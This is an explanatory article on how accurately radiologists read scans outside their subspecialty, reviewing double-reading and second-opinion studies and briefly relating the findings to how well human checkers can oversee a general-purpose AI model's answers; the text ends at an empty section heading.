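# How accurate experts are outside their own subspecialty, and what this means for checking AI work

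## What counts as working outside one's subspecialty?

Radiologists diagnose disease from images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. One who mostly reads brain scans might be asked, on an evening when no bone specialist is on duty, to report an MRI scan of a tumour in a thigh bone. This radiologist is qualified to report the scan and learned to read bone images years ago, but has seldom seen this kind of tumour since. The report might be nearly as good as a bone specialist's or much worse, and the surgeon who receives it can't easily tell which.

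Like radiologists, pathologists, auditors and scientific reviewers qualify in a broad field, practise in a narrow part of it, and occasionally judge work just outside that part. Radiology is well suited to studying such judgments because researchers have compared different radiologists' readings of the same images since the tuberculosis screening programmes of the late 1940s.

### How radiology divides its work

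American radiologists train in the whole field before they subspecialize. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education sets the rules for this training, called residency, and its *Program Requirements for Graduate Medical Education in Diagnostic Radiology* (2025) list ten categories of content: breast, cardiac, gastrointestinal, musculoskeletal, neurologic, pediatric, reproductive and endocrine, thoracic, urinary, and vascular. Residency includes 48 months of radiology, of which a resident may spend at most 16 in any single practice domain.

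A fellowship then adds at least 12 months of supervised work in one area. Under ACGME's *Program Requirements for Graduate Medical Education in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (2021), fellows must have access to patients with the entire range of disorders of bones, joints and soft tissues, including tumours. According to the same document, fellows can already practise independently in their core specialty, so a fellowship deepens knowledge without changing what the doctor may report. The thigh tumour would be a demanding case even for these fellows. ACGME's *Musculoskeletal Radiology Supplemental Guide* (2021) classes primary bone tumours, which start in the bone instead of spreading to it, as "uncommon" conditions that a fellow masters after injuries, infections and metastases. The highest level on the guide's scale describes a radiologist whom colleagues in other subspecialties contact about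 unexpected findings.

Certificates mark the borders between subspecialties only roughly. Certification Matters' *American Board of Radiology*, a guide to US medical certificates, lists neuroradiology, nuclear radiology, pediatric radiology and pain medicine as certificates a diagnostic radiologist can add. Musculoskeletal radiology is not on the list, so only training and caseload identify a bone specialist. Neuroradiology also includes the spine, so a tumour in a vertebra belongs to both subspecialties, but the same tumour in the thigh belongs only to musculoskeletal radiology.

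Practice can also substitute for a fellowship. ABR's *Subspecialties for Diagnostic Radiology* describes a route to certification for people who have worked on the subspecialty faculty of a teaching institution, either for two years with at least 75% of their clinical work in the area or for three years with at least 50%. Subspecialties also split further; the *Summary of the proceedings of the International Summit 2015* mentions brain, head and neck, spine, paediatric and interventional work as divisions within neuroradiology.

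### How many radiologists stay in one area

The American College of Radiology reports that nearly all US radiology residents go on to a fellowship. But many of them then work across several areas. Researchers usually identify subspecialists from bills sent to Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. They count radiologists as subspecialists if more than half of their work is in one area, and as generalists otherwise.

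By that rule the share of generalists is falling, though estimates of it differ. Rosenkrantz, Hughes and Duszak (2020), in *Increasing Subspecialization of the National Radiologist Workforce*, found that subspecialists rose from 37.1% of radiologists in 2012 to 44.6% in 2017, which leaves 55.4% generalists. *Study: Radiology Subspecialization Continues to Grow* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) reports figures from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute that put subspecialists at 45.6% in 2014 and 57.0% in 2021, which leaves 43% generalists. Yet Malhotra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Gender differences in provider practice characteristics and medicare payment & services*, counted 15,830 generalists among 28,931 diagnostic radiologists in 2021, or 55%, down from 56% in 2017. Part of the gap arises because Malhotra and colleagues left out interventional and nuclear radiologists, most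 of whom the institute would count as subspecialists. That doesn't explain all of it, because the institute's figure for 2014 is also about seven points above that of Rosenkrantz and colleagues, who included both groups. Generalists probably made up between 43% and 55% of US radiologists in 2021.

The word "generalist" is a little misleading, because most generalists have two or three specialities, and for some of them bones will be one. In *Practice Characteristics of the United States General Radiologist Workforce*, Rosenkrantz, Fleishon and colleagues (2020) found that 85% of 12,438 generalists had at least two areas that each took up more than a quarter of their work. Only 0.4% had no such area. "Subspecialist" is also imprecise, because someone who passes the 50% mark may still do almost half their work in other areas.

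How much radiologists work outside their subspecialty depends largely on where they work. In the institute's data, radiologists in practices with a rural site were 29% less likely to work as subspecialists the following year. RSNA's *Study Shows More than Half Radiologists are Generalists vs. Subspecialists* explains that five radiologists who cover part of a state cannot all specialise. In large departments, the way work is handed out can also lead radiologists to read outside their subspecialty. *Subspecialized radiology reporting* describes a department of 22 radiologists, 17 of them with fellowship training, in which everyone picked examinations from one common list regardless of training. The department moved to reporting by subspecialty in January 2017.

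A study can define an expert's subspecialty by fellowship or by recent caseload, and the two tests will classify some people differently. A radiologist with a brain fellowship who has spent a third of each week on bones for ten years is an outsider on bone cases by fellowship, but hardly one by caseload. Under either test, a matched reader is an expert whose subspecialty is the same as the case's, and an unmatched reader is one whose subspecialty is different. Radiology papers often call these readers "concordant" and "discordant", which can be confusing because other papers use the same words for two reports that agree or differ.

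### The measures

Most of the evidence comes from double reading, in which two radiologists read the same images. The second reading is a second opinion if someone else has already reported the case. The discrepancy rate is the share of cases in which the two readings differ. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) includes 46 studies, one of which found a discrepancy rate of 30% in 512 CT scans of injured patients.

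Those differences changed care in only 2.3% of cases. Researchers therefore also count major discrepancies, which are large enough to affect care, but studies define "major" differently. When radiologists at another hospital reread 143 CT scans of cancer patients, they found major discrepancies in 17% of cases, and treatment changed in 3%.

When two readers disagree, at least one reading is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. In a French study of 177 whole-body scans after accidents, the second reader found injuries that the first had missed in 85 patients, and overlooked injuries in 14. To find out who was right, researchers need a reference standard, which is independent evidence such as a tissue sample or the view through an endoscope. For 60 X-ray examinations of the bowel in Geijer and Geijer's review, the reference standard was colonoscopy.

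When a study has a reference standard, accuracy can be measured with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real abnormalities that a reader reports, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader calls normal. In the bowel study, a single reader had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%, so the reader would report 68 of 100 diseased cases and raise a false alarm in 4 of 100 healthy ones. Double reading raised sensitivity to 82% but lowered specificity to 91%. A reader can raise sensitivity and lower specificity merely by reporting more doubtful findings, so if a study gives only one of the two figures, a change in caution can look like a change in skill.

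Relative risk is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another, so 1 means no difference. If unmatched readers err in 6 cases out of 100 and matched readers in 4, the relative risk is 1.5. It is also 1.5 if they err in 6 and 4 cases out of 10,000. Rates are often that low in large studies of routine cases, so a high relative risk may involve very few patients.

### Three comparisons that get confused

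Someone who claims that experts "collapse" outside their subspecialty may have any of three comparisons in mind. Invented figures help to keep them apart. Suppose that three kinds of radiologist read the same brain scans and the same bone tumours, with these percentages correct:

| Reader | Brain scans | Bone tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologist | 90 | 74 |
| Musculoskeletal radiologist | 79 | 86 |
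| Generalist | 82 | 80 |

A study that compares the musculoskeletal radiologist with the generalist on the tumours finds a gap of 6 points. This gap is a benefit of specialising, but it cannot show that anyone's accuracy fell, because nobody in the comparison worked outside their own subspecialty. It also does not prove that training caused the difference, since subspecialists may differ from generalists in other ways, such as the hospitals they work in and the clinical information they receive. Much of the second-opinion literature makes roughly this comparison, with a subspecialist rereading a report from elsewhere.

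Measuring how much accuracy an expert loses outside their subspecialty requires testing the same expert inside and outside it. The neuroradiologist scores 90 on brain cases and 74 on bone tumours, a drop of 16 points. Bone tumours are harder even for specialists, since musculoskeletal radiologists score 86 on them while neuroradiologists score 90 on brain cases. That difference accounts for 4 of the 16 points, leaving 12. A study that tested neuroradiologists on both kinds of case, but didn't test musculoskeletal radiologists on the tumours, would report the full 16.

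Whether a loss of 12 points counts as a collapse depends on how the neuroradiologist then compares with a generalist or a trainee. In the table, the neuroradiologist scores 6 points below the generalist on tumours, which suggests that narrow practice weakens performance outside the narrow area. If the neuroradiologist had scored 80 instead of 74, the loss would still be 6 points after the allowance for difficulty, but he or she would read tumours exactly as well as the generalist. That would not be a collapse, because only the specialist's advantage would be gone. A score of 60 could fairly be called a collapse if residents scored 65.

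Showing that experts' accuracy collapses outside their subspecialty therefore requires evidence that the same people become much less accurate there, after accounting for the difficulty of the cases. The case is much stronger if they are also less accurate than colleagues who never specialised. Comparing them only with generalists provides weaker evidence than it seems to, because many generalists spend a quarter of their time on the area in question.

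Studies often combine these designs. Geijer and Geijer list an American evaluation of 485,661 chest X-rays that compared chest radiologists with radiologists from outside the chest section. The two groups had the same overall rate of wrong diagnoses, though the radiologists from outside the section made more seemingly obvious mistakes. This kind of comparison does not measure how accurately those radiologists read images in their own subspecialties, so it cannot show how much their accuracy drops when they work outside them.

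### Making a judgment and checking one

The radiologist with the thigh tumour has to make a diagnosis from scratch. Reading a colleague's report on that tumour and deciding whether to sign it is a different task, and someone who is good at one may not be good at the other. A proposed answer may help an unmatched reader by drawing attention to a feature they would have overlooked, but it may also lead them towards a mistake.

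Double-reading studies include both fresh judgment and checking, often under one name. Some second readers work without seeing the first report, and researchers compare the two readings. Others check the first report with it in front of them, which is how double reading commonly works in the clinic. Methods of settling disagreements differ in the same way. In arbitration, a third reader looks at each specific disagreement and rules on it. In what radiologists call pseudo-arbitration, the third reader reports the images without knowing what the others disagreed about, and that report serves as the casting vote. When eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays in a 1978 study, pseudo-arbitration was the most effective way of combining their readings and cut errors by 37%.

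Sensitivity and specificity also apply to checkers, with faulty reports in place of diseased patients. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error, and that a checker catches 70% of the faulty reports and leaves 98% of the sound ones alone. The checker corrects 35 reports, misses 15 faulty ones, and wrongly changes 19 sound ones. The discrepancy rate, the share of reports changed, is 5.4%, which is close to the true error rate of 5% even though the checker missed 30% of the faulty reports. A less able checker who caught half of the faulty reports and wrongly changed 3% of the sound ones would produce almost the same rate, 5.35%. Counting disagreements can therefore hide the loss of accuracy that one would want to detect in an unmatched checker.

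This matters for AI oversight, in which people check the outputs of AI systems to correct them, to train on the judgments or to decide whether to rely on them. A hospital can try to send the thigh tumour to a bone specialist. But a general-purpose AI model answers questions about the tumour, the brain scan and the mammogram, and about law and chemistry too, while each person checking its answers specialises in very few of these areas. If a model's radiology answers were spread evenly over the ten categories of the residency curriculum, a checker matched for two of them would be unmatched for 80% of the answers, before counting any that draw on several areas at once. A handful of qualified radiologists could check such a model if their accuracy held up well outside their subspecialties. If it fell below a generalist's, they could approve many errors, and their rate of disagreement with the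 model would do little to reveal the problem.

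## How often do subspecialists overturn a first radiology reading?

Patients who move to a specialist hospital usually bring their scans and the reports on them, and a subspecialist there often reads the scans again. Medicare claims for second readings of CT scans rose by 811% between 1999 and 2012, according to a count cited in *Discrepancies between primary and secondary interpretations of pediatric nuclear medicine imaging examinations* (Hoeksema, Hayatghaibi and colleagues, 2025). Hospitals keep both reports, so researchers can compare large numbers of them without arranging new readings.

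### The pooled estimate

In a 2018 meta-analysis, Rosenkrantz and colleagues combined 29 studies covering 12,676 second readings. Yee (2018) reports in *Second image interpretations change patient management* that the second reading differed from the first in 32.2% of cases and changed the patient's management in 18.6%. When the two readings differed, the second was the accurate one 90.5% of the time. Disagreement was least common in trauma (19.7%) and neuroradiology (23.8%), and most common in breast imaging (39.9%) and body imaging (43.8%).

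These figures imply an error rate for each reader. In 1,000 cases, the readers would differ on 322, with the second reader right in 291 of those and the first in 31. If both are right whenever they agree, the first reader is wrong in about 29% of cases and the second in about 3%. These rates include many differences that had no effect on treatment.

The assumption that agreement means both are right is generous, because two radiologists can make the same mistake. Suppose they did so in 5% of the 678 cases on which they agreed. Each would then have 34 more errors, and the rates would be 32.5% and 6.5%. The first reader would be five times as likely to be wrong as the second, instead of more than nine times. But the gap between them would still be 26 percentage points, because shared errors count equally against both. It depends only on the cases where they differ:

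0.322 × (0.905 − 0.095) ≈ 0.26

The 26-point figure follows from the 32.2%, the 90.5%, and the assumption that these cases resemble ordinary radiology, and there are reasons to doubt all three.

### Rates in single studies

Geijer and Geijer published a review of 46 studies in the same year but did not pool the results, because the studies' definitions of an important discrepancy varied too much. They found significant discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%. This range is compatible with the 32.2% figure, which includes minor differences. It is better compared with the 18.6% of cases in which management changed, which is near the top of the range.

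Jordan and colleagues (2006) reported the lowest rate. They had neuroradiologists reread 1,081 emergency head CTs and found four errors that mattered. *Second Opinion Interpretations by Specialty Radiologists at a Pediatric Hospital* (Eakins, Ellis and colleagues, 2012) compared reports on children sent to a specialist hospital and found a rate of 22%. *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (Chalian and colleagues, 2016) found a higher rate when three musculoskeletal radiologists reread CT and MRI examinations from elsewhere.

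Two studies of brain and spine imaging fall in between. *The role of specialist neuroradiology second opinion reporting* (Briggs, Flynn and colleagues, 2008) examined a year of second opinions on scans that general radiologists had read first. Zan and colleagues (2010), whose study is in Geijer and Geijer's review, looked at a much larger set of scans from outside hospitals.

Overturn rates in recent studies have been low to moderate. Crone, VanZant and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams*, studied accident victims transferred to a trauma centre. Lijnen, Vierling and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical impact of routine second‑opinion reading of [¹⁸F]FDG‑PET/CT*, studied Dutch patients with bladder cancer, whose PET/CT scans combine ordinary CT with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive sugar.

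| Examinations read again | Number | Major discrepancies | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musculoskeletal CT and MRI | 2,326 | 26.2% | Chalian and colleagues |
| Mixed examinations of children | 773 | 21.7% | Eakins and colleagues |
| Nuclear medicine scans of children | 358 | 17% | Hoeksema and colleagues |
| Brain and spine scans, on request | 506 | 13% | Briggs and colleagues |
| Scans of transferred trauma patients | 301 | 8.6% | Crone and colleagues |
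| Brain and spine scans from outside hospitals | 4,534 | 7.7% | Zan and colleagues |
| PET/CT scans for bladder cancer | 600 | 5.5% | Lijnen and colleagues |
| Emergency head CT | 1,081 | 0.4% | Jordan and colleagues |

Rates also vary within studies. Chalian and colleagues found important differences in 36.3% of 911 tumour cases, compared with 19.7% of the other cases. Eakins and colleagues found major disagreements in 12.6% of brain, head and neck studies but 32.6% of body scans. Some cancer studies report even higher rates. In *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, a study of head and neck cancer, a neuroradiologist's second opinion changed the stage in 56% of cases and the treatment in 38%.

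### Which cases get a second reading

Briggs and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues both compared neuroradiologists with general radiologists, but the rates they found differ more than thirtyfold. Jordan and colleagues used emergency and urgent head CTs, where the main task is to find or rule out a few dangerous conditions. Other evidence also suggests that subspecialists add little to such work. Davenport, Khalatbari and colleagues (2020) concluded that radiologists with different skills and experience appear interchangeable for major clinical outcomes when they read emergency CT scans for headache, though their reports led to different amounts of further care. In the Briggs study, someone, usually a neurologist, had asked for another opinion on each scan, so many of the scans were presumably puzzling.

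X-rays of children show a similar contrast. At the hospital Eakins and colleagues studied, doctors seldom requested second readings of plain X-rays, but when they did, the subspecialist made a major change in 15 of 41 cases (37%). Bisset and Crowe (2014), also in Geijer and Geijer's review, had a paediatric radiologist reread 3,865 X-rays of children's limbs without seeing the original reports. They counted every missed or wrongly reported abnormality, without assessing whether it mattered to the patient, and still found errors in only 2.7% of the X-rays. The two studies covered somewhat different body parts, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

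Random samples of adult cases also show low rates of significant error. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013), a panel of experienced academic radiologists reviewed 200 to 300 randomly selected cases from each radiologist being assessed. The panel found significant errors in 3.5% of cases overall, and individual radiologists' rates ranged from below 1% to above 7%. Body imaging and neuroradiology had the highest rates.

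A hospital that rereads all outside scans may still see an unusual mix of patients. Chalian, Del Grande and colleagues (2013), in *Second-opinion Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, explain that their hospital required a second opinion on all outside imaging, so doctors had not picked out the doubtful scans. Yet tumours made up 39% of the examinations in the 2016 paper, far more than a typical radiologist would see.

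Routine rereading elsewhere led to fewer changes. According to Radiology Business' *Emergency overreads change care for 92% of patients with discrepant outside reports*, UW Medicine rereads the advanced scans of every patient transferred to it for emergency care, and found discrepancies in 669 of 5,834, or about 12%. Lijnen and colleagues, who included consecutive patients from 45 hospitals, suggest that earlier PET/CT studies overestimated the value of second readings because many covered only readings a doctor had requested. At the larger of their two centres, the rate fell from 8.4% in 2015–2020 to 3.3% in 2021–2024.

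Because the referred cases were difficult, the 26-point gap between the readers can't be used as an estimate of the gap on all cases. The difficulty alone doesn't make the comparison unfair, since both read the same images.

A less obvious form of selection does make the comparison unfair, because the first report often influences who gets transferred. Eakins and colleagues list 64 abdominal CT scans that outside radiologists had read as appendicitis, and the subspecialists disagreed with 31 of those readings. A mistaken reading of appendicitis could send a child to the specialist hospital, where a subspecialist would overturn it. A child whose scan the local radiologist had correctly called normal would more often go home, and that reading would never enter the study. The same list includes 29 scans that outside radiologists had called normal, and the subspecialists disagreed with 17 of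 those readings. These children probably had symptoms that worried someone despite the normal report, so this rate is a poor guide to how often normal reports are wrong.

### What counts as a major discrepancy

The discrepancy rate for a single set of scans can vary widely depending on what is counted. Crone and colleagues found some discrepancy in 24.9% of their 301 examinations and a major one in 8.6%. They counted a discrepancy as major if it changed the patient's management, but in 12 of the 26 major discrepancies the only change was further imaging. Seven examinations, or 2.3%, led to surgery or another invasive procedure. The rate of major discrepancies is higher when counted by patient. The 301 examinations came from 135 patients, of whom 18.5% had a major discrepancy.

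Other researchers used different thresholds. Eakins and colleagues counted differences that could alter care or prognosis, whether or not they did. One radiologist judged this for brain, head and neck scans and another for the rest, often without knowing the details of the patient's treatment. Lijnen and colleagues decided in advance to count only certain changes to the reading of whether and how far the cancer had spread. Even under that rule, treatment changed for only 22 of the 33 patients with a discrepancy, because the others needed the same treatment either way.

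The discrepancy rate can also fall when researchers check the discrepancies. Virarkar, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations of abdominal imaging studies*, found discrepancies in 131 of 375 outside reports at a cancer hospital. They confirmed 88, and treatment changed in 42. A summary could truthfully give a rate of 35%, 23% or 11%, depending on which of these it counted.

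Judges can disagree about whether two reports differ meaningfully, even when they use the same definition. In the study by Hoeksema and colleagues, a radiologist in fellowship training compared the two reports on each scan and found meaningful changes in 80 of 358 cases, or 22%. More experienced radiologists, two per pair of reports, then reviewed those 80 pairs and 80 that the fellow had considered unchanged, without knowing the fellow's verdict. The fellow and both reviewers agreed on only 100 of the 160 pairs. A majority vote reduced the number of changed cases to 60, or 17%. An oncologist who reviewed the fellow's 80 changed cases agreed with the fellow on 66, so the stricter radiologists were not necessarily better at identifying changes that matter for treatment.

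The musculoskeletal figure also changed between papers. In 2013, Chalian and colleagues reported clinically important differences in 472 of 2,326 examinations, or 20.3%. In the 2016 paper the number was 610, or 26.2%, apparently for the same examinations and on the same kind of five-point scale. Both times they reported very good agreement between the two fellows who did the scoring (0.93, where 1 is perfect). Evidently, two people who score reports together can agree closely even when their shared threshold shifts enough to change the rate by several percentage points.

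### How often the second reader is right

Study results vary much less on which reader is right than on how often readers differ. The second reading was correct in 82% of the disagreements that Chalian and colleagues could check, 84% of Zan's and 90% of Eakins's. In the head and neck cancer study, it was correct in 93% of surgical cases. Lijnen and colleagues found support for the second reading in 20 of 25 cases, though they caution that they did not set out to measure accuracy.

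Applied to single studies, the earlier arithmetic gives error rates of 21.5% for the first reader and 4.7% for the second in Chalian's examinations, and 4.4% and 1.1% in Lijnen's. The first reader's error rate was almost five times as high in Chalian's study as in Lijnen's, but in both studies the first reader was wrong between four and five times as often as the second. The ratio between the readers therefore depends little on the discrepancy rate, which makes the subspecialist's advantage on disputed cases more credible than any single estimate of that rate.

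Even so, researchers could check only some of the disagreements. Chalian and colleagues had pathology reports for 407 of their 610 important discrepancies. If the subspecialist was right in only half of the remaining 203, the share of discrepancies the subspecialist got right falls from 82% to 71%, and the gap between the readers shrinks from 17 points to 11. The subspecialist may well have been right less often in the unchecked cases. Surgeons take tissue when a lesion looks worrying, and by then they often have the second opinion. If a subspecialist wrongly calls a tumour harmless, there may be no biopsy to reveal the mistake.

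Eakins and colleagues checked 96 cases, all major disagreements. In four, neither radiologist had made the correct diagnosis. Excluding those four, they found that the second reading was more accurate in 90.2% of cases; with them included, the figure is 86%. They checked no cases in which the readers agreed, so their study can't show how often readers agreed but were both wrong.

The second reader also has more to work with. Lijnen's second readers had the original report, clinical information and earlier scans, so they could keep what the first reader got right and concentrate on what was missing. The 3% error rate in the pooled estimate is therefore for two radiologists working in sequence and the 29% is for one working alone, so the difference is not purely one of skill.

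Some researchers have tried to allow for this. Hatzoglou, Haque and Holodny reviewed 300 second opinions at a cancer centre and excluded 15 because the outside reader had lacked information that the second reader had. Pearson's *Oncologic neurorads giving second-opinion reads hit 100 percent correct rate* describes a later paper from the same project, in which two neuro-oncologists and a surgeon judged that 42 of 283 second opinions would have altered treatment or the stage of disease. The subspecialist was right in all 35 cases with enough follow-up. With so few cases, the true share could be as low as 90%, which would still be a large advantage.

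Seeing the first report can also hide errors, because it may draw the second reader towards the first reader's conclusion. *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (Guérin, Jamali and colleagues, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of CT studies by Wu and colleagues (2014), in which the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second reader knew the first report and 12.1% when the second reader did not, though the 12.1% could be anything from 4.4% to 29.4%. Crone and colleagues attribute these figures to Geijer and Geijer, who pooled no results.

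Tact may have a similar effect. In interviews described in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, Dutch cancer doctors who gave second opinions said they avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. If radiologists do the same, some disagreements never reach the written report. Some biases therefore raise the measured rate of disagreement and others lower it, and nobody has measured them well enough to produce a corrected figure.

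A few results are hard to attribute to the design alone. Geijer and Geijer's review includes a Danish study of chest CT in 841 patients with bowel cancer. The original reports had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 92% and 100% for a chest radiologist. A greater readiness to report doubtful findings can't explain the higher sensitivity, because specificity did not fall. Yee's *Second opinions change half of breast imaging results* describes a similar pattern among women without a cancer diagnosis. Subspecialists found 35% more cancers and helped to avoid 25% of the recommended biopsies that would have been benign.

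### How much do specialists disagree with one another?

Neuroradiologists sometimes disagree with each other, so not every change they make to an outside report can be put down to a difference in specialty. In *Quality Control in Neuroradiology*, Babiarz and Yousem (2012) describe a university department where neuroradiologists reviewed 1,000 examinations that colleagues had already reported. They found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.0%, with rates for individual neuroradiologists ranging from 0% to 7.7%. In Zan's study, which Yousem also co-wrote, neuroradiologists changed 7.7% of outside readings in a clinically important way. Comparing the two overall rates suggests that about a quarter of those changes would have occurred even if the first reader had been a neuroradiologist.

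The 2.0% figure may be too low, because Babiarz and Yousem's reviewers could see the earlier reports and were judging people they worked with. Guérin and colleagues removed both influences. Two of eight neuroradiologists in Montreal read each of 119 outpatient head CTs as part of their normal workload, without knowing which patients were in the study or what the other reader had written. In 15.1% of cases, the two reports contradicted each other on a clinically relevant finding or one of them left it out. The researchers had expected about 5%. Most of the discrepancies did not affect treatment, so the 15.1% isn't directly comparable with the 2.0%.

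The gap between the Montreal figure and the 0.4% that Jordan and colleagues found must come mostly from differences in blinding, definitions and patients. Otherwise, neuroradiologists would disagree with each other far more than they disagree with general radiologists, which is hardly believable. It is therefore unsafe to compare discrepancy rates across studies.

Most second-opinion studies don't have another general radiologist reread the same referred scans with the same history and the first report in hand. If they did, researchers could subtract that radiologist's corrections from the subspecialist's and attribute the rest to subspecialty knowledge. Any second reader might catch some of the errors. In a French study from Geijer and Geijer's review, second readers who were no more specialised than the first reviewed the whole-body CTs of 105 accident victims and found that the first readers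 had missed 280 of 765 injuries, including 31 major ones.

Subspecialty knowledge should matter more when the first reader saw an abnormality but misjudged what it was than when the reader missed it. Most of the discrepancies in Chalian's study were misjudgments of this kind. But in Kabadi and Krishnaraj's (2017) study of 362 outside scans, also in Geijer and Geijer's review, 64% of the errors were failures to see the abnormality. The share of corrections that requires a subspecialist probably varies a lot by type of scan.

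The first reader also may not have been a generalist. Hoeksema and colleagues looked up the radiologists whose reports their department had meaningfully changed. Of the 50 whose specialty they give, 28 were subspecialists in nuclear medicine, 11 were paediatric radiologists and 6 were general radiologists. The nine second readers were all paediatric radiologists with a special interest in nuclear medicine, but only two had completed a nuclear radiology fellowship. So the first reader of a child's nuclear medicine scan could specialise in the technique but not in children. We can't tell from these numbers which group made errors more often, because the researchers did not look up who had written the reports that were not meaningfully changed.

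In *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic*, a 2026 study of small growths in the lung, experts reviewed the original CT reports and found incorrect recommendations in none of the 46 by specialist radiologists, 7 of 80 (9%) by other radiologists at the hospital, and 17 of 116 (15%) by outside contractors. Because there were only 46 specialist reports, the specialists' true error rate could be as high as about 8%. The contractors' higher rate may also reflect their working conditions or their access to earlier scans.

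"Non-specialist" here could still mean a generalist or a subspecialist in something else, and most second-opinion studies are ambiguous in the same way. To find out how accuracy changes outside a radiologist's own training, researchers need to know what that training was. Chong, Hanna and colleagues (2022) had this information for the 5.9 million examinations in *Interpretations of Examinations Outside of Radiologists' Fellowship Training*.

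## Do specialists make more errors outside their own training?

The best evidence of a sharp drop comes from a far smaller set of scans, from 571 patients at a bone and soft-tissue tumour service in Philadelphia. In *Second opinions in orthopedic oncology imaging*, Rozenberg, Kenneally and colleagues (2019) searched online for the training of the radiologist who first reported each scan, and compared that report with a second opinion from the hospital's own musculoskeletal radiologists. The two reports differed in a clinically significant way in 9.2% of cases (17 of 184) when the first radiologist had completed a musculoskeletal fellowship, and in 27.9% (108 of 387) when they had not. In one case the first report attributed a lump on a woman's shin to a collection of blood, but a biopsy showed a sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue.

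The first reports came from 236 radiologists, none of whom wrote more than seven, so a handful of poor readers can't account for the gap. The gap also doesn't simply reflect better hospitals, because most of the matched radiologists worked in private practice, where their discrepancy rate was 9.9%. Their rate at teaching institutions was 5.8%, but that figure comes from only 34 cases.

The second opinions came out of a weekly conference with the tumour surgeons, so pathology, available for 128 patients, is a more independent check. Matched first readers agreed with the pathology results in 34 of 41 cases (83%), unmatched first readers in 52 of 87 (60%), and the second opinion in 119 of 128 (93%). With so few cases, the true gap between matched and unmatched readers could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero. About 22% of patients in each group had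 pathology results, so surgeons do not appear to have taken biopsies more readily in one group than in the other.

Rozenberg and colleagues found a much smaller gap in discrepancies after statistical adjustment. They report the gap as an odds ratio, where the odds of a discrepancy are the number of cases with one divided by the number without. The odds were 108 to 279 for unmatched readers and 17 to 167 for matched readers, so the unadjusted odds ratio is 3.8. It fell to 1.36 after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age and sex, the part of the body and several facts about the radiologist. If matched readers have a discrepancy rate of 9.2%, an odds ratio of 1.36 implies a rate of about 12% for unmatched readers, compared with their unadjusted rate of 28%.

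The adjusted odds ratio also doesn't fit its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, which runs from 1.23 to 2.49. An odds ratio is usually the geometric mean of its two limits, which here would be 1.75, so at least one of the three numbers is probably a misprint. If the lower limit is wrong, it should be about 0.74, and the adjusted result would show no clear difference. But even the upper limit of 2.49 is well below 3.8, so something other than the fellowship seems to explain much of the gap.

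One possible explanation is time since residency, which averaged 19.1 years for the unmatched radiologists and 10.6 for the matched ones. The groups barely differed in how many Medicare patients they billed for, how ill those patients were, or how many radiologists worked at teaching institutions. Older radiologists are probably less likely to have a fellowship, so the effects of age and training are hard to separate in a sample of this size. The study is good evidence that the unmatched group did worse on tumours, but it doesn't reliably show how much the lack of a fellowship contributed.

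Like most second-opinion studies, it also leaves open what the unmatched radiologists had trained in.

### Emergency scans read from a distance

Chong and colleagues avoided that ambiguity. Their 269 radiologists all had a fellowship in neuroradiology, abdominal or musculoskeletal radiology, and the 5.9 million examinations came from the same three areas, so a reader whose training didn't match the examination was always a subspecialist in another area. This design is close to what is needed to measure a loss of accuracy, because the same group of people read both inside and outside their training.

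The radiologists worked for a teleradiology company, which reads scans remotely for community hospitals. Between 2012 and 2016 they wrote preliminary reports on urgent examinations, and a radiologist at the hospital wrote the final report. If the two reports differed, the hospital radiologist could notify the company, whose quality committee rated the discrepancy major or minor. According to Hospital Healthcare, the company's radiologist had fellowship training that matched the type of examination in 40% of cases.

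For common examinations, the rate of major discrepancies was 13 per 10,000 for matched readers and 14 per 10,000 for unmatched readers. The relative risk for matched readers was 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.01, so unmatched readers could have had anywhere from 1% fewer major discrepancies to 23% more. For advanced examinations, matched readers had the higher rate, at 26 per 10,000 against 18, a relative risk of 1.45. Chong and colleagues concluded that matching readers to examinations "may not reduce diagnostic discrepancies", according to Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations*.

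Some of the same researchers later split the data by subspecialty in *Subspecialty-Specific Analysis of Discrepancy Rates of Examinations Outside of Radiologists' Fellowship Training* (Roth, Hanna and colleagues, 2023). They found that radiologists reading within their fellowship training ("matched readers") had fewer major discrepancies in some subspecialties and more in others. In this table, a relative risk below 1 favours matched readers.

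| Examinations | Common | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiology | 0.52 | 1.59 |
| Abdominal | No significant difference | 1.79 |
| Musculoskeletal | 1.84 | No significant difference |

In the combined data, matched and unmatched readers performed almost equally on common examinations because opposite results in different specialties averaged out. Matched readers had about half as many major discrepancies on common brain and spine scans but 84% more on common musculoskeletal scans, and there was no clear difference on common abdominal scans. On the same types of common scan, matched readers had 57% fewer minor discrepancies for brain and spine, 30% fewer for musculoskeletal and 54% more for abdominal.

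A neuroradiology fellowship is unlikely to both halve a radiologist's serious errors on common scans and raise them by 59% on advanced ones. Roth and colleagues call the higher rates for matched readers unexpected. The hardest advanced scans may have tended to reach the matched readers, or hospital radiologists may have disagreed with specialists' more detailed reports for reasons other than error. The study had no reference standard, so neither explanation can be ruled out. The benefit for common neuroradiology scans is more plausible, but evidence from other studies is mixed. Of the neuroradiology studies that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, two showed a benefit from a subspecialist's second opinion and two did not.

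### What voluntary reporting can hide

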